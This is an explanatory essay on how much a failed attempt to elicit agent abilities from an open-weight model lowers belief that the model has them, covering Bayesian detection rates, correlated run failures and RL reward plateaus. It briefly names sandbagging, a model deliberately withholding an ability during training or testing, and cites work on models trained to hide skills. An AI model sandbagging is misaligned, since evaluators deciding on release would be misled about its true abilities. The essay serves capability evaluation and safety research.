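# Interpreting failed elicitation as evidence that a model cannot act as an agent

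## What a failed elicitation run is, and the claims it could support

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers set by training), so that anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Some of these models are tool-like: they answer single requests and have had little or no training in acting over many steps. An agent pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions, using tools and responding to the results. Outsiders can try to turn a published tool-like model into an agent, so a developer or an independent evaluator may try first. In August 2025, OpenAI reported such an attempt with its gpt-oss model in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. These attempts are a form of elicitation, which is any effort (through prompting, tools or further training) to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task.

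The timing matters because a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, gives this as a reason for safety testing. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a framework in December 2026 that sets conditions for its future releases, including restrictions on opening weights. Under rules like these, a release could go ahead because a test found no dangerous ability.

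### A run in which the score hardly moved

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba tuned to follow instructions, on 3,255 command-line tasks such as managing files, reading logs and querying databases. Training took about two days on four A100 graphics processors. They then tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that people had written and checked by hand and that were not used in training. The model solved 2.2% of them before training and 3.4% afterwards, roughly the difference between two tasks and three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong commercial model of late 2025, scored 42.8% with a more elaborate set-up.

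Gandhi and colleagues were not testing for danger, and they present the result as a gain. On their own test set, which came from the same generator as the training tasks, the model's score rose from 10.7% to 53.3%. But if an evaluator had decided beforehand that a score of 20% on Terminal-Bench would count as acting as an agent, the same run would be a negative result, because the model still scores below that threshold after the elicitation attempt.

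### What goes into a run and what comes out

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower body of material, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the material is example solutions, often transcripts of a stronger model at work, and the model being trained becomes more likely to produce the same text. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) used about 490,000 transcripts from DeepSeek-V3.2 in this way in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*.

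Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task, so it needs no example solutions. The model makes many complete attempts, called rollouts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Gandhi and colleagues ran 16 rollouts per task and gave a reward of 1 if the final checks passed and 0 otherwise. The model can learn little from a task if all 16 rollouts fail.

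Both methods need an environment made up of the tasks, the simulated computer the model works on, and the scoring rule. A Terminal-Bench task comes with a written instruction, a sealed-off computer system containing the necessary files, a program that checks the end state, and a reference solution. Gandhi and colleagues had a language model write their training tasks and the checks. They kept only the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model solved at least once in 16 tries, discarding about half.

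The harness is the software between the model and the environment. Terminus 2, the harness published alongside Terminal-Bench, shows the model the current terminal screen and asks for a reply in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to type and whether the task is complete. It types the commands, shows the model the new screen, and repeats. Gandhi and colleagues wrote a simpler harness, which accepts one command per turn and stops the run after 16 turns in training and 64 in testing. A model that finds the right command but gets the format wrong fails, just as a model that doesn't know what to do fails.

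The evaluator also chooses a budget (compute, data, staff and time) and a pass mark, which is the score that will count as acting as an agent. The result is much weaker evidence if the evaluator chooses the pass mark after seeing it.

A failed elicitation run produces a headline score, a record of reward during training, a score on fresh tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, and a full transcript of every rollout. Gandhi and colleagues read the transcripts of their strongest model, a version of Qwen3-8B, on the Terminal-Bench tasks that it never solved. The model got stuck repeating the same commands in 39% of those tasks and ran out of turns in 26%, with some overlap.

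### Three claims

An evaluator with a negative result in hand might use it to support any of these:

1. The release claim: the model does not act as an agent as released.
2. The latent-ability claim: the model has no latent ability to act as an agent, that is, no ability that it already has but does not show under ordinary prompting.
3. The budget claim: nobody with budget B could train the model to act as an agent.

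The fine-tuning run adds little to the release claim, because the score before training already supports it, at least for the tasks and harness in question. A decision to publish weights depends mostly on the budget claim, which is much harder to establish.

Pi and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a larger open-weight model from the same family, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It scored 3.4% as released and 27.4% after supervised fine-tuning, with the same harness. With a pass mark of 20%, the release claim is true of this model, but the budget claim is false for any B that covers the resources Pi and colleagues used, including 128 graphics processors for training.

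The amount that B has to cover then fell within months. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (June 2026) reports that training on about 15,300 transcripts, roughly 3% of the data that Pi and colleagues had used, brought the same model to 24.3%. *NexForge* (July 2026) reports that training on another set of synthetic tasks raised the model from 5.6% to 32.3%.

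More groups have worked with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and its scores differ widely by procedure. The table adds figures from *SETA* (2026), another project that builds training environments for terminal agents.

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | Pi and colleagues |
| RL, by the OpenThoughts-Agent project | 4.9% | *SETA* |
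| Supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 transcripts, then RL | 6.7% | Gandhi and colleagues |
| Supervised fine-tuning on about 15,300 transcripts | 11.8% | *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* |
| RL in the SETA environments, best run | 12% | *SETA* |
| Supervised fine-tuning on about 490,000 transcripts | 13.0% | Pi and colleagues |

The teams did not all use the same harness, and the margins of error run to about two points, so small gaps mean little, but the large ones matter. With a pass mark of 10%, two of these five training procedures give a negative result and three a positive one, although all five started from the same published model. An evaluator who had tried only one of the two weaker procedures could not have told from the score that the stronger ones existed.

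### Revealing an ability and teaching one

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define two terms that separate the release claim from the latent-ability claim. A system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In their example of translating French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not. They add that it is difficult to show that a model does not possess a capability, since there may be a prompt that nobody has found yet.

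A pretrained base model can fail at a task in one format and solve it in another. Base models have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and in a standard harness they often produce malformed runs. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed how tasks were presented without changing the models' weights. It laid out the exchange as a log for the model to continue, supplied the first three steps from another model's attempt, and gave a short hint if the model repeated itself or submitted too early. The best base model then solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The layout alone had a large effect. On a sample of 100 of these tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% in the log format and 4% when the whole exchange had to be in JSON, a rigid data format.

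This is good evidence of latent ability, though it is debatable whether the prompt was "reasonable". The three borrowed steps can point the model towards the relevant files, although Qin and colleagues checked that they do not contain the fix. A "base model" may also have had some training on agent behaviour. In a model that the team pretrained itself, the success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that first added transcripts of such behaviour, along with longer inputs.

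Fine-tuning makes results harder to interpret because it can either reveal an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. The number of training examples is a rough guide to which happened. A model that performs well after a handful of examples very probably had the ability already, because so few examples cannot teach much. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single example was often enough to restore skills they had deliberately trained models to hide. They class very large fine-tuning runs as teaching, and half a million transcripts can teach a model a great deal. There is no natural boundary in between, so an evaluator who wants a cutoff has to choose one, such as a thousand examples, and state it.

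The difference is essential to the latent-ability claim. Qwen3-32B reached 27.4% after training on 490,000 transcripts, but training on that scale may have supplied the ability to do terminal work, so the score does not show whether the model had any of that ability beforehand. An evaluator testing for latent ability therefore has to keep the training light and accept that light training can miss abilities the model has.

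For the budget claim, it does not matter whether the model already had an ability or was taught it, because someone who downloads the weights can use the resulting agent either way. A test of this claim should use every means the assumed user would have, including teaching the model. Greenblatt and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of possessing a capability leaves out what users with access to the weights could easily obtain by fine-tuning. Even proof that an open-weight model did not possess an ability would therefore not show that it was safe to publish.

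### Bounding the users and bounding the model

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a related distinction in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could do with a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do on its own in deployment, if situations there triggered dangerous behaviour that the tests had not.

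The latent-ability claim belongs to the second kind. The worry is about abilities the model already has, so teaching it during the test distorts the result. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever it sees the date 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn that, but its success would not be evidence about whether it would have misbehaved without the training.

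The budget claim is a case of human-bounding, with the evaluator's own team standing in for the outside users. Redwood Research argues that, as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed, the question is how the two groups compare in labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors are a fair substitute for a few lone terrorists, but not for the whole machine-learning research community, whose fine-tuning methods keep improving. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if the answer changes. After an open release, it can repeat the test but not withdraw the model. The value of B for an open-weight model therefore has to allow for better methods as well as more money.

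Both kinds of elicitation are meant to find an upper limit on what a model can do, but a run by itself establishes only a lower limit. If a model scores 3.4% after training, it can score at least 3.4%. Concluding that no user will get much more requires ruling out the other reasons the score might be low.

### Why a run can come out negative

How much a negative result should lower confidence that the model has the ability depends on how likely that result would be under each of the following explanations.

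- No ability: the model cannot do the tasks, and training at this budget cannot teach it to.
- Too little training: the model was still improving, or would have improved with more data, as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did in the experiments of Pi and colleagues when the training data grew from 1% of the set to all of it.
- Bad settings: a choice that looked sensible held the model back, as when Pi and colleagues kept only the successful synthetic transcripts and Qwen3-8B reached 5.1% instead of 12.4%.
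- A faulty or unsuitable environment: the tasks, the checks or the machinery beneath them gave the model the wrong lessons or none, and in *Tmax* (2026) reducing noise from the infrastructure could make the difference between an RL run that collapsed after 300 steps and one that trained smoothly to 1,000.
- Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging: the model holds back, in training or in the test, an ability that it would use elsewhere.

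More than one of these can be true of the same run, and the other outputs help to tell them apart. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on fresh tasks from the team's own generator, so the training itself was probably not broken. That result leaves open whether those tasks were too unlike Terminal-Bench, whether two days were too few, and whether a model of that size could have done much better. Gandhi and colleagues found that in about half of its failures, their stronger Qwen3-8B stopped early with a wrong solution rather than looping or running out of turns. These failures were often in fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics, where they judged that the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

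## How far a negative result should lower belief

A run can come out negative for reasons other than missing ability, but missing ability is a tempting explanation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on RL, describes a failed attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs from SWE-bench, and attributes the failure to the model being too small. According to the collection, fixing a bug in a full codebase requires finding the fault, reasoning across several files and writing a correct edit, and a model of that size does all of this correctly only occasionally, by luck. On this account, RL makes a model more reliable at things it already sometimes does but cannot add a new ability, so neither the training nor the reward was to blame.

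That diagnosis could be right. The failure is stronger evidence for it if the run would probably have succeeded with a model that could learn the task. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much stronger.

### Updating the odds

Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 models have an ability. An evaluator tests them all with an elicitation procedure that finds the ability in 90% of the models that have it and gives no false positives. The procedure finds the ability in 450 models and fails to find it in 550, of which 50 have it. An evaluator who sees a failure and knows nothing else about the model should therefore lower the estimated chance that it has the ability from 50% to 50 in 550, or about 9%.

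The general calculation uses two probabilities. The detection rate, q1, is the probability that the procedure succeeds if the model has the ability. The false-success rate, q0, is the probability that the procedure appears to succeed if the model lacks the ability, for example because test answers leaked into the training data or a faulty check passes an empty solution. The probability of failure is 1 − q1 if the model has the ability and 1 − q0 if it doesn't.

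Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% is odds of 1 and a belief of 80% is odds of 4. A failure changes them as follows:

odds after the failure = odds before × (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

With q0 = 0 and q1 = 0.9, the odds fall from 1 to 0.1, which converts to a probability of 0.1 / 1.1, the same 9%. The table shows the belief remaining after one failure for two starting points, with q0 = 0.

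| Detection rate (q1) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 76% |

An evaluator might start out 80% confident that a model can act as an agent, because similar models have become agents after moderate training. If the elicitation procedure detects the ability in 90% of models that have it, a failure lowers that confidence to about 29%. If the procedure detects it in only 20%, a failure lowers the confidence to about 76%.

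A false-success rate above zero weakens the evidence from a failure. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.5, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of five, instead of ten when q0 is zero, and a belief of 50% drops to 17%. This matters most for the latent-ability claim, since heavy training can succeed by teaching the task. Suppose 95% of models with the latent ability pass after such training, and 70% of models without it also pass. A success then raises a 50% belief only to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%.

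The detection rate also depends on which claim the evaluator is testing. The budget claim is that someone with budget B could train the model past the pass mark, and q1 is the chance that the evaluator's run would also pass if that claim is true. A larger B lowers q1, because the run covers a smaller share of what outsiders could try. Three of the five published training procedures for Qwen3-8B passed a mark of 10% on Terminal-Bench. If an evaluator's run were a random draw from those five, q1 would be 0.6 and a failure would lower a 50% belief to 29%. But five procedures on one model are a poor basis for estimating a rate, and teams are more likely to publish training that worked.

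Stronger abilities are also easier to detect. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this with a test sensitivity function, which allows an evaluation's efficacy to differ between levels of danger. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% belief that no user could turn the model into an agent, 25% that users could get it just past the pass mark, and 25% that they could get it far past. If the procedure detects the weaker potential 30% of the time and the stronger 90% of the time, a failed elicitation raises the probability of no potential to 71%, leaves the weaker potential at 25%, and lowers the stronger to 4%.

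Most of these inputs are judgements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to weigh evidence this way. The safety case was a structured argument that current models are safe because they lack the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. Two reviewers asked whether each body of evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful, since the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The formula is more dependable in reverse, for finding the detection rate that a conclusion depends on. Anyone who goes from 50% to 5% after a single failure is assuming a q1 of about 0.95.

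### The evidential ceiling

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint, derives the same formula for red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Its two hypotheses are elevated risk and acceptable risk, but the algebra also applies to elicitation runs. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that any single evaluation outcome can shift the odds, given the evaluator's testing budget. The ceiling for results that point towards danger is separate from the one for results that point towards safety. An evaluator who has values for the two rates can calculate both ceilings before running any tests.

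Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds. If a procedure succeeds on 90% of models that can act as agents (q1 = 0.9) and 10% of models that can't (q0 = 0.1), a failure multiplies the odds that a model can act as an agent by 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. That is 3.17 bits of evidence, and it lowers a belief of 50% to 10%. If both rates are 0.9, a failure provides zero bits, because it is equally likely with either kind of model. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five independent failures provide 2.92 bits in total, which is less than a single failure provides when q0 = 0.1.

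Kaur concludes that a high success rate is weak evidence that a procedure is a good test. For agents, a training recipe that nearly always raises the score past the pass mark is a good test of latent ability only if it succeeds much less often with models that lacked the ability beforehand.

Kaur chose the rates in these examples to show the structure of the result and states that they are not estimates for any published procedure. Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur considers q0 even harder to estimate, because it requires knowing how often the procedure appears to succeed with a model that lacks the property in question. An evaluator who can only put an upper limit on q0 can use that limit in the formula, which errs on the side of caution by understating the evidence.

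Relabelling or re-aggregating existing results cannot raise the limit on how far they should lower belief that the model can act as an agent. Reading the transcripts of a failed run can still add evidence if the original result was only a pass or a fail, because the transcripts contain information that the score leaves out.

How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. Release is then justified only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, with q0 = 0, a single failed run meets that standard only if q1 is at least 0.99. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, it takes three failures, provided they are independent, because two reduce the odds only by a factor of 81.

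### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

Runs in an elicitation project usually share a harness, an environment and a training recipe. If one of these has a fault that blocks success, every run fails. Suppose the chance of such a fault is 0.3 and that, without one, a model that has the ability succeeds on each run with probability 0.8. The chance that a single run succeeds for such a model is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

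Suppose a model without the ability always fails, and a model with it fails 44% of single runs. If five runs were independent, the chance that all five would fail despite the ability would be 0.44^5, or 1.6%, and five failures would lower a 50% belief that the model has the ability to 1.6%. Now suppose the runs share a possible fault, which has a 30% chance of being present and makes every run fail, and that each run fails 20% of the time without it. The chance that all five fail despite the ability is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2^5, or about 30%, and five failures lower the belief only to 23%.

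| Number of runs, all failed | Belief left if the runs are independent | Belief left if they can share a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 23% |

Runs after the third add almost no information. Even after a thousand failures, the probability that the model can act as an agent would still be 23%, because the detection rate of the whole series cannot rise above 0.7. Kaur's regulator therefore could never reach odds of 1 in 100 by repeating the runs.

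Changing the design helps much more than repeating the same one. If the evaluator runs two designs five times each, and each design has an independent 0.3 chance of a blocking fault, the chance that all ten runs miss an ability the model has is about 0.09, and a 50% belief that the model has it falls to about 8%. Most of that gain disappears if both designs use the same faulty scoring program. Evaluators can find such faults by checking the training, the settings, the tasks and the harness, and each clean check lowers the 0.3 chance.

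Kaur also argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, and that counting a hundred overstates the evidence. Kaur defines independent replication as starting the procedure again with a different operator or seed and no shared state. For fine-tuning, a new random seed (which changes the order of the data and the model's random choices) is not enough, because a fault in the harness or training recipe can recur in the new run.

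The problem also affects formal guarantees. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a test record with no successes certifies about an agent that makes many attempts at a long task. Its bounds require a limit on the agent's chance of success that holds after every possible history. An average is not enough, as the paper shows with a two-step task in which every attempt succeeds if a hidden factor is present and fails if it is absent. If the factor is present with probability r, each step's average success rate over fresh campaigns is r. Treating the steps as independent gives r squared for the whole task, but the true figure is r. If r were 10%, the independent calculation would give 1%.

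### What zero successes in n tasks shows

If a model attempts 100 test tasks after training and solves none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its success rate of about 3 divided by the number of tasks, here 3%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were p, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^100. At p = 3% that chance is just under 5%, so a higher rate would make the result quite unlikely. A model that solves none of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has an upper limit of about 3.3% for tasks of that kind.

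The rule assumes that the tasks are independent, but test tasks often come in families. Kaur uses a standard correction for this and describes it as a first-order approximation. With 25 tasks per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 100 tasks provide roughly as much information as 29 independent ones, so a limit near 10% is more realistic than 3%.

More importantly, zero successes in 100 tasks bounds the success rate of only one trained version of the model, in one harness, with one set of limits on time and turns. It places no limit on what the same published weights could do after different training. Medicine has a similar problem with side-effects that no trial participant reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for samples of more than 30 people, also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. A trial can record zero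 headaches in any number of patients if nobody asks the patients about them.

A model can fail every attempt at a problem and still solve it after brief training. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families problems in made-up algebraic systems, each needing two to five operations in sequence. They picked out the problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the success rate. They then trained the models with RL for 100 steps, using only single-operation problems. Afterwards, the models solved 22.6% of the previously failed problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those was 60%.

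Wang and colleagues explain the jump by the way success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step chain 0.24% of the time, and 128 attempts will all fail about three times in four. At 70% per step, the chain succeeds 17% of the time. This bears on the diagnosis in *What Broke & Why*. RL may well only sharpen what a model can already do, but sharpening the separate steps can make a whole task solvable that the model had never solved. RL that fails on whole bugs might therefore still succeed if it starts with smaller parts of the same work. Algebra problems divide into steps far more neatly than software bugs do, so the experiment shows that such a route can exist, but not that it exists for coding agents.

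A low success rate may also be enough for a user who can keep trying. At 3% per attempt, 100 independent attempts at a task give a 95% chance of at least one success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their bounds to a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024), which divided a task called "Implement paper" into four milestones. The testers ran the agent ten times from a prepared starting point at each milestone, and two Gemini 1.0 models failed all 40 unguided runs.

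Whether those zeros are reassuring depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at a 97.5% confidence level. They count each try at one milestone as an attempt. Their analytic bound allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. With the same test results, the limit falls to 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. An agent whose files survive a failed step is closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that the agent in use is never better at any milestone than the agent in the test, which the test does not check.

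### Does a failure show much at all?

Some evaluators doubt that any failed elicitation can be serious evidence that a model lacks an ability. They argue that a single success proves a model can do a task, but no number of failures proves it cannot, because nobody can try every prompt, tool and training recipe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, make this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They write that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance.

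Their main example comes from computer security. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow problems, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software weaknesses. When a project called Naptime gave the same model different tools and instructions, the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. No one could have told from the first score alone that a better set-up was available.

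A large automated benchmark is a poor tool for finding the best a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that measuring average performance requires large samples, whereas a few well-supported attempts can show what a model can do at its best. In a small sample, a person can step in when the agent meets a CAPTCHA or a broken server, which is impractical across hundreds of tasks. Fine-tuning can also miss what a model can do. Redwood Research worries less about models that deliberately resist training than about "more boring failures", such as supervised fine-tuning that needs more examples than the evaluator has, or models that would do better with strategies no human demonstrator would use.

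A failed elicitation is stronger evidence that a model cannot act as an agent when the procedure was more likely to succeed on a capable model. If a procedure turns nine in ten capable models into agents and almost never produces a false success, its failure cuts the odds that the model is capable by close to a factor of ten, though it does not prove the model incapable. Kaur argues that the same holds for benchmarks of harmful output, where a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed harm if harm is common enough to be expected. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which is a stronger tool than an ordinary user's prompts. A study on the website of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that attacks that alter a model's weights gave conservative estimates of how well prompt-based attacks would do.

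Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They write that a failed test could be informative about misuse by people if the evaluators were better than potential attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They add that this is extremely hard to achieve in practice and that publishing the weights puts attackers in essentially the same position as the evaluators.

Both sides can therefore use the same formula, but they disagree about q1. Someone who thinks a failure shows almost nothing, and so lowers their belief only from 50% to 48%, is treating the detection rate as about 0.08. That is reasonable if the claim is that no procedure will ever succeed, because today's run tests only a tiny fraction of the procedures that may be tried in future. Kaur also finds that a null result is very weak evidence that a model would fail under every procedure. A rate that low is much less reasonable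 if the claim is that a small team with a month and a few dozen graphics processors could not succeed, and the evaluator has just tried for longer, with more hardware and better demonstrations.

The GPT-4 Turbo case does not settle which detection rate to use for a new test. A defender of strong procedures can answer that the first set-up was weak and its low score deserved little weight, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that the evaluators had no reliable way to know this at the time. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, runs into the same difficulty. It accepts supervised fine-tuning as evidence that the elicitation was adequate, but notes that better demonstrations could have produced a better score. Its remedy is a conservative threshold. If the evaluator sets the pass mark well below the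 dangerous level, a model that could reach that level should clear the mark even after mediocre training, which raises q1 for dangerous abilities.

Not knowing the detection rate q1 is different from knowing that it is low. Suppose an evaluator considers every value of q1 between 0 and 1 equally likely, and takes q0 to be zero. The average detection rate is then 0.5, so one failure lowers a 50% belief that the model has the ability to 33%. Each further failure is weaker evidence than the last, because failures also make it more likely that the procedure is poor at detecting the ability. If runs are independent, bringing the belief below 1% takes seven failures when the detection rate is known to be 0.5, but about a hundred when it is unknown. Testing the procedure on models known to have the ability can make most of those runs unnecessary.

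## Checking whether the model was trained long enough and with workable settings

An evaluator who cannot measure a procedure's detection rate can still check a run's logs for signs of two common faults that would have lowered it, stopping too soon and choosing settings that do not work. This check matters most for RL, because an RL run can show no progress for days and then suddenly succeed.

### Why a run can sit at zero

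GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, has the model make a group of attempts at the same task, then makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how far it scored above or below the group's average. If one attempt in a group of eight scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.125, so the successful attempt counts for +0.875 and each failure for −0.125, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

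An exploration failure is a run in which the model almost never produces a success that training could reinforce. Suppose a model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts. Then only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success (1 − 0.999^8), and the rest provide no training signal. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 16,000 attempts have about a 20% chance of containing no success (0.9999^16,000). Two evaluators could run the same procedure on the same model with that budget, and one might get an early success while the other gets none.

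Agent tasks are especially prone to this because a model has to get many steps right in a row, and the probabilities multiply. Many agent environments, including the one built by Gandhi and colleagues, also score only the final state, so a rollout that gets nineteen of twenty steps right earns the same zero as one that goes wrong immediately.

### A plateau that ended and one that did not

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to do something it never manages without it. They took the rules of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and rewrote them as a small programming language that no model could have seen in training. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the machine must accept a tape if it contains a given sequence of colours, such as one blue followed by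 three reds. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts.

The team then trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle. With the usual reward (1 if the program passes every test case, 0 otherwise), the model made no progress. Next they rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved at first, but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. Continuing from there, they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped, and the trained model solved nearly all the held-out puzzles.

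The plateau ended when the model found a method that worked. Sun and colleagues print its answers to one puzzle. Before training, the model designed a machine that rejected the tape at the first colour that did not match, but after training it designed one that went back to an earlier state and kept scanning.

The partial-credit stage left the headline score at practically zero, but it probably mattered a great deal. The runs produced 768 rollouts per step. If 1 in 10,000 of them passed every test, training would produce a success about once every 13 steps, or roughly 35 times over 450 steps, even if the rate never rose. A test on 100 puzzles would almost certainly give a score of 0% whether the rate was 1 in 10,000 or exactly zero.

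A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs, so the partial-credit stage and the plateau together lasted roughly 40 hours. An evaluator who stopped training after one day would have reported that the model could not learn the puzzles.

Testing only the final weights can also miss an ability that an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) showed. On another puzzle family, REGEX, the same model's score again jumped after a long plateau, but it collapsed when training continued. The same plateau and jump appeared when Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, trained on HAS, and when Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls.

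Some plateaus did not end, as in PREPEND, a harder task family in which the machine has to put a given sequence at the front of the tape. Under the partial-credit reward, the share of test cases passed rose slightly and then stalled, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that partial credit does not always work and that its success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the tasks.

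The HAS result challenges an argument by Yue and colleagues (2025) that RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do with enough attempts. A defender could reply that the partial-credit stage strengthened separate skills the model already had, much as Wang and colleagues found with multi-step algebra. An evaluator testing the budget claim does not need to settle this, because the model failed all 128 attempts, failed again after ordinary RL, and mastered the puzzles once the team changed the reward.

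These puzzles are far simpler than agent work. The model answers each one in a single response, and the test cases already provide partial credit. For a long task on a simulated computer, the evaluator may have to invent a partial score, and a poor one could reward the wrong behaviour.

### Why the mix of tasks affects the length of a plateau

Plateaus of this kind also follow mathematically in a simplified setting. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model starts from a given state and must apply L moves in the right order. The reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise. The model is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models. It can already carry out any single move, so RL only has to teach it which move comes next.

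Let Δ be the margin by which the model prefers the correct move to an unrelated one at each step, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. The strength of the learning signal is then proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

With Δ = 0.5, the signal is about 0.016 for a task of 5 moves and about 10⁻¹⁴ for a task of 45. With Δ = 0.9, the figures are 0.059 and 0.0009. The signal is negligible for long tasks until the model is quite good at each step. Extra rollouts do not help in this setting, because the calculation already uses the exact average over all possible rollouts.

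Shorter tasks can raise Δ until longer ones become learnable. Huang and colleagues train on a mix of lengths, each R times the one before, and call a length mastered when the model succeeds 99% of the time. Their theorem on plateaus covers large values of R. After the model masters one length, its success rate on the next stays below 1% for a number of steps of the order

(L_max / η) × d^(C − 1)

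Here L_max is the greatest length, η is the size of each training step, d is the number of possible states, and C is a constant that depends on the strength of the model's single-move skill. Once the success rate passes 1%, the model masters length L within at most about (L_max / η) × L more steps. If d is large, reaching 1% takes much longer than going from 1% to mastery. When R is a small constant such as 2 or 3, the bound on the time to reach 1% shrinks by a factor that is a power of d.

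The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Besides the single layer and the ready-made skill, it requires that the model starts with no preference among the moves, that a wrong sequence of moves almost never reaches the right final state, and that d tends to infinity. Its tasks differ only in length, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard real-world problems may also need rarer skills, or planning and search, which their analysis leaves out. The result shows that a model can master a task after a period of flat reward. An evaluator cannot use it to decide how many steps to wait, because nobody can determine d or C for a real model.

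The team also used RL to train real models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers, passing 90% accuracy within 100 steps. In a separate run on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger model, learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers. An evaluator who saw only the smaller model's five-digit run could not have told a plateau from a real limit.

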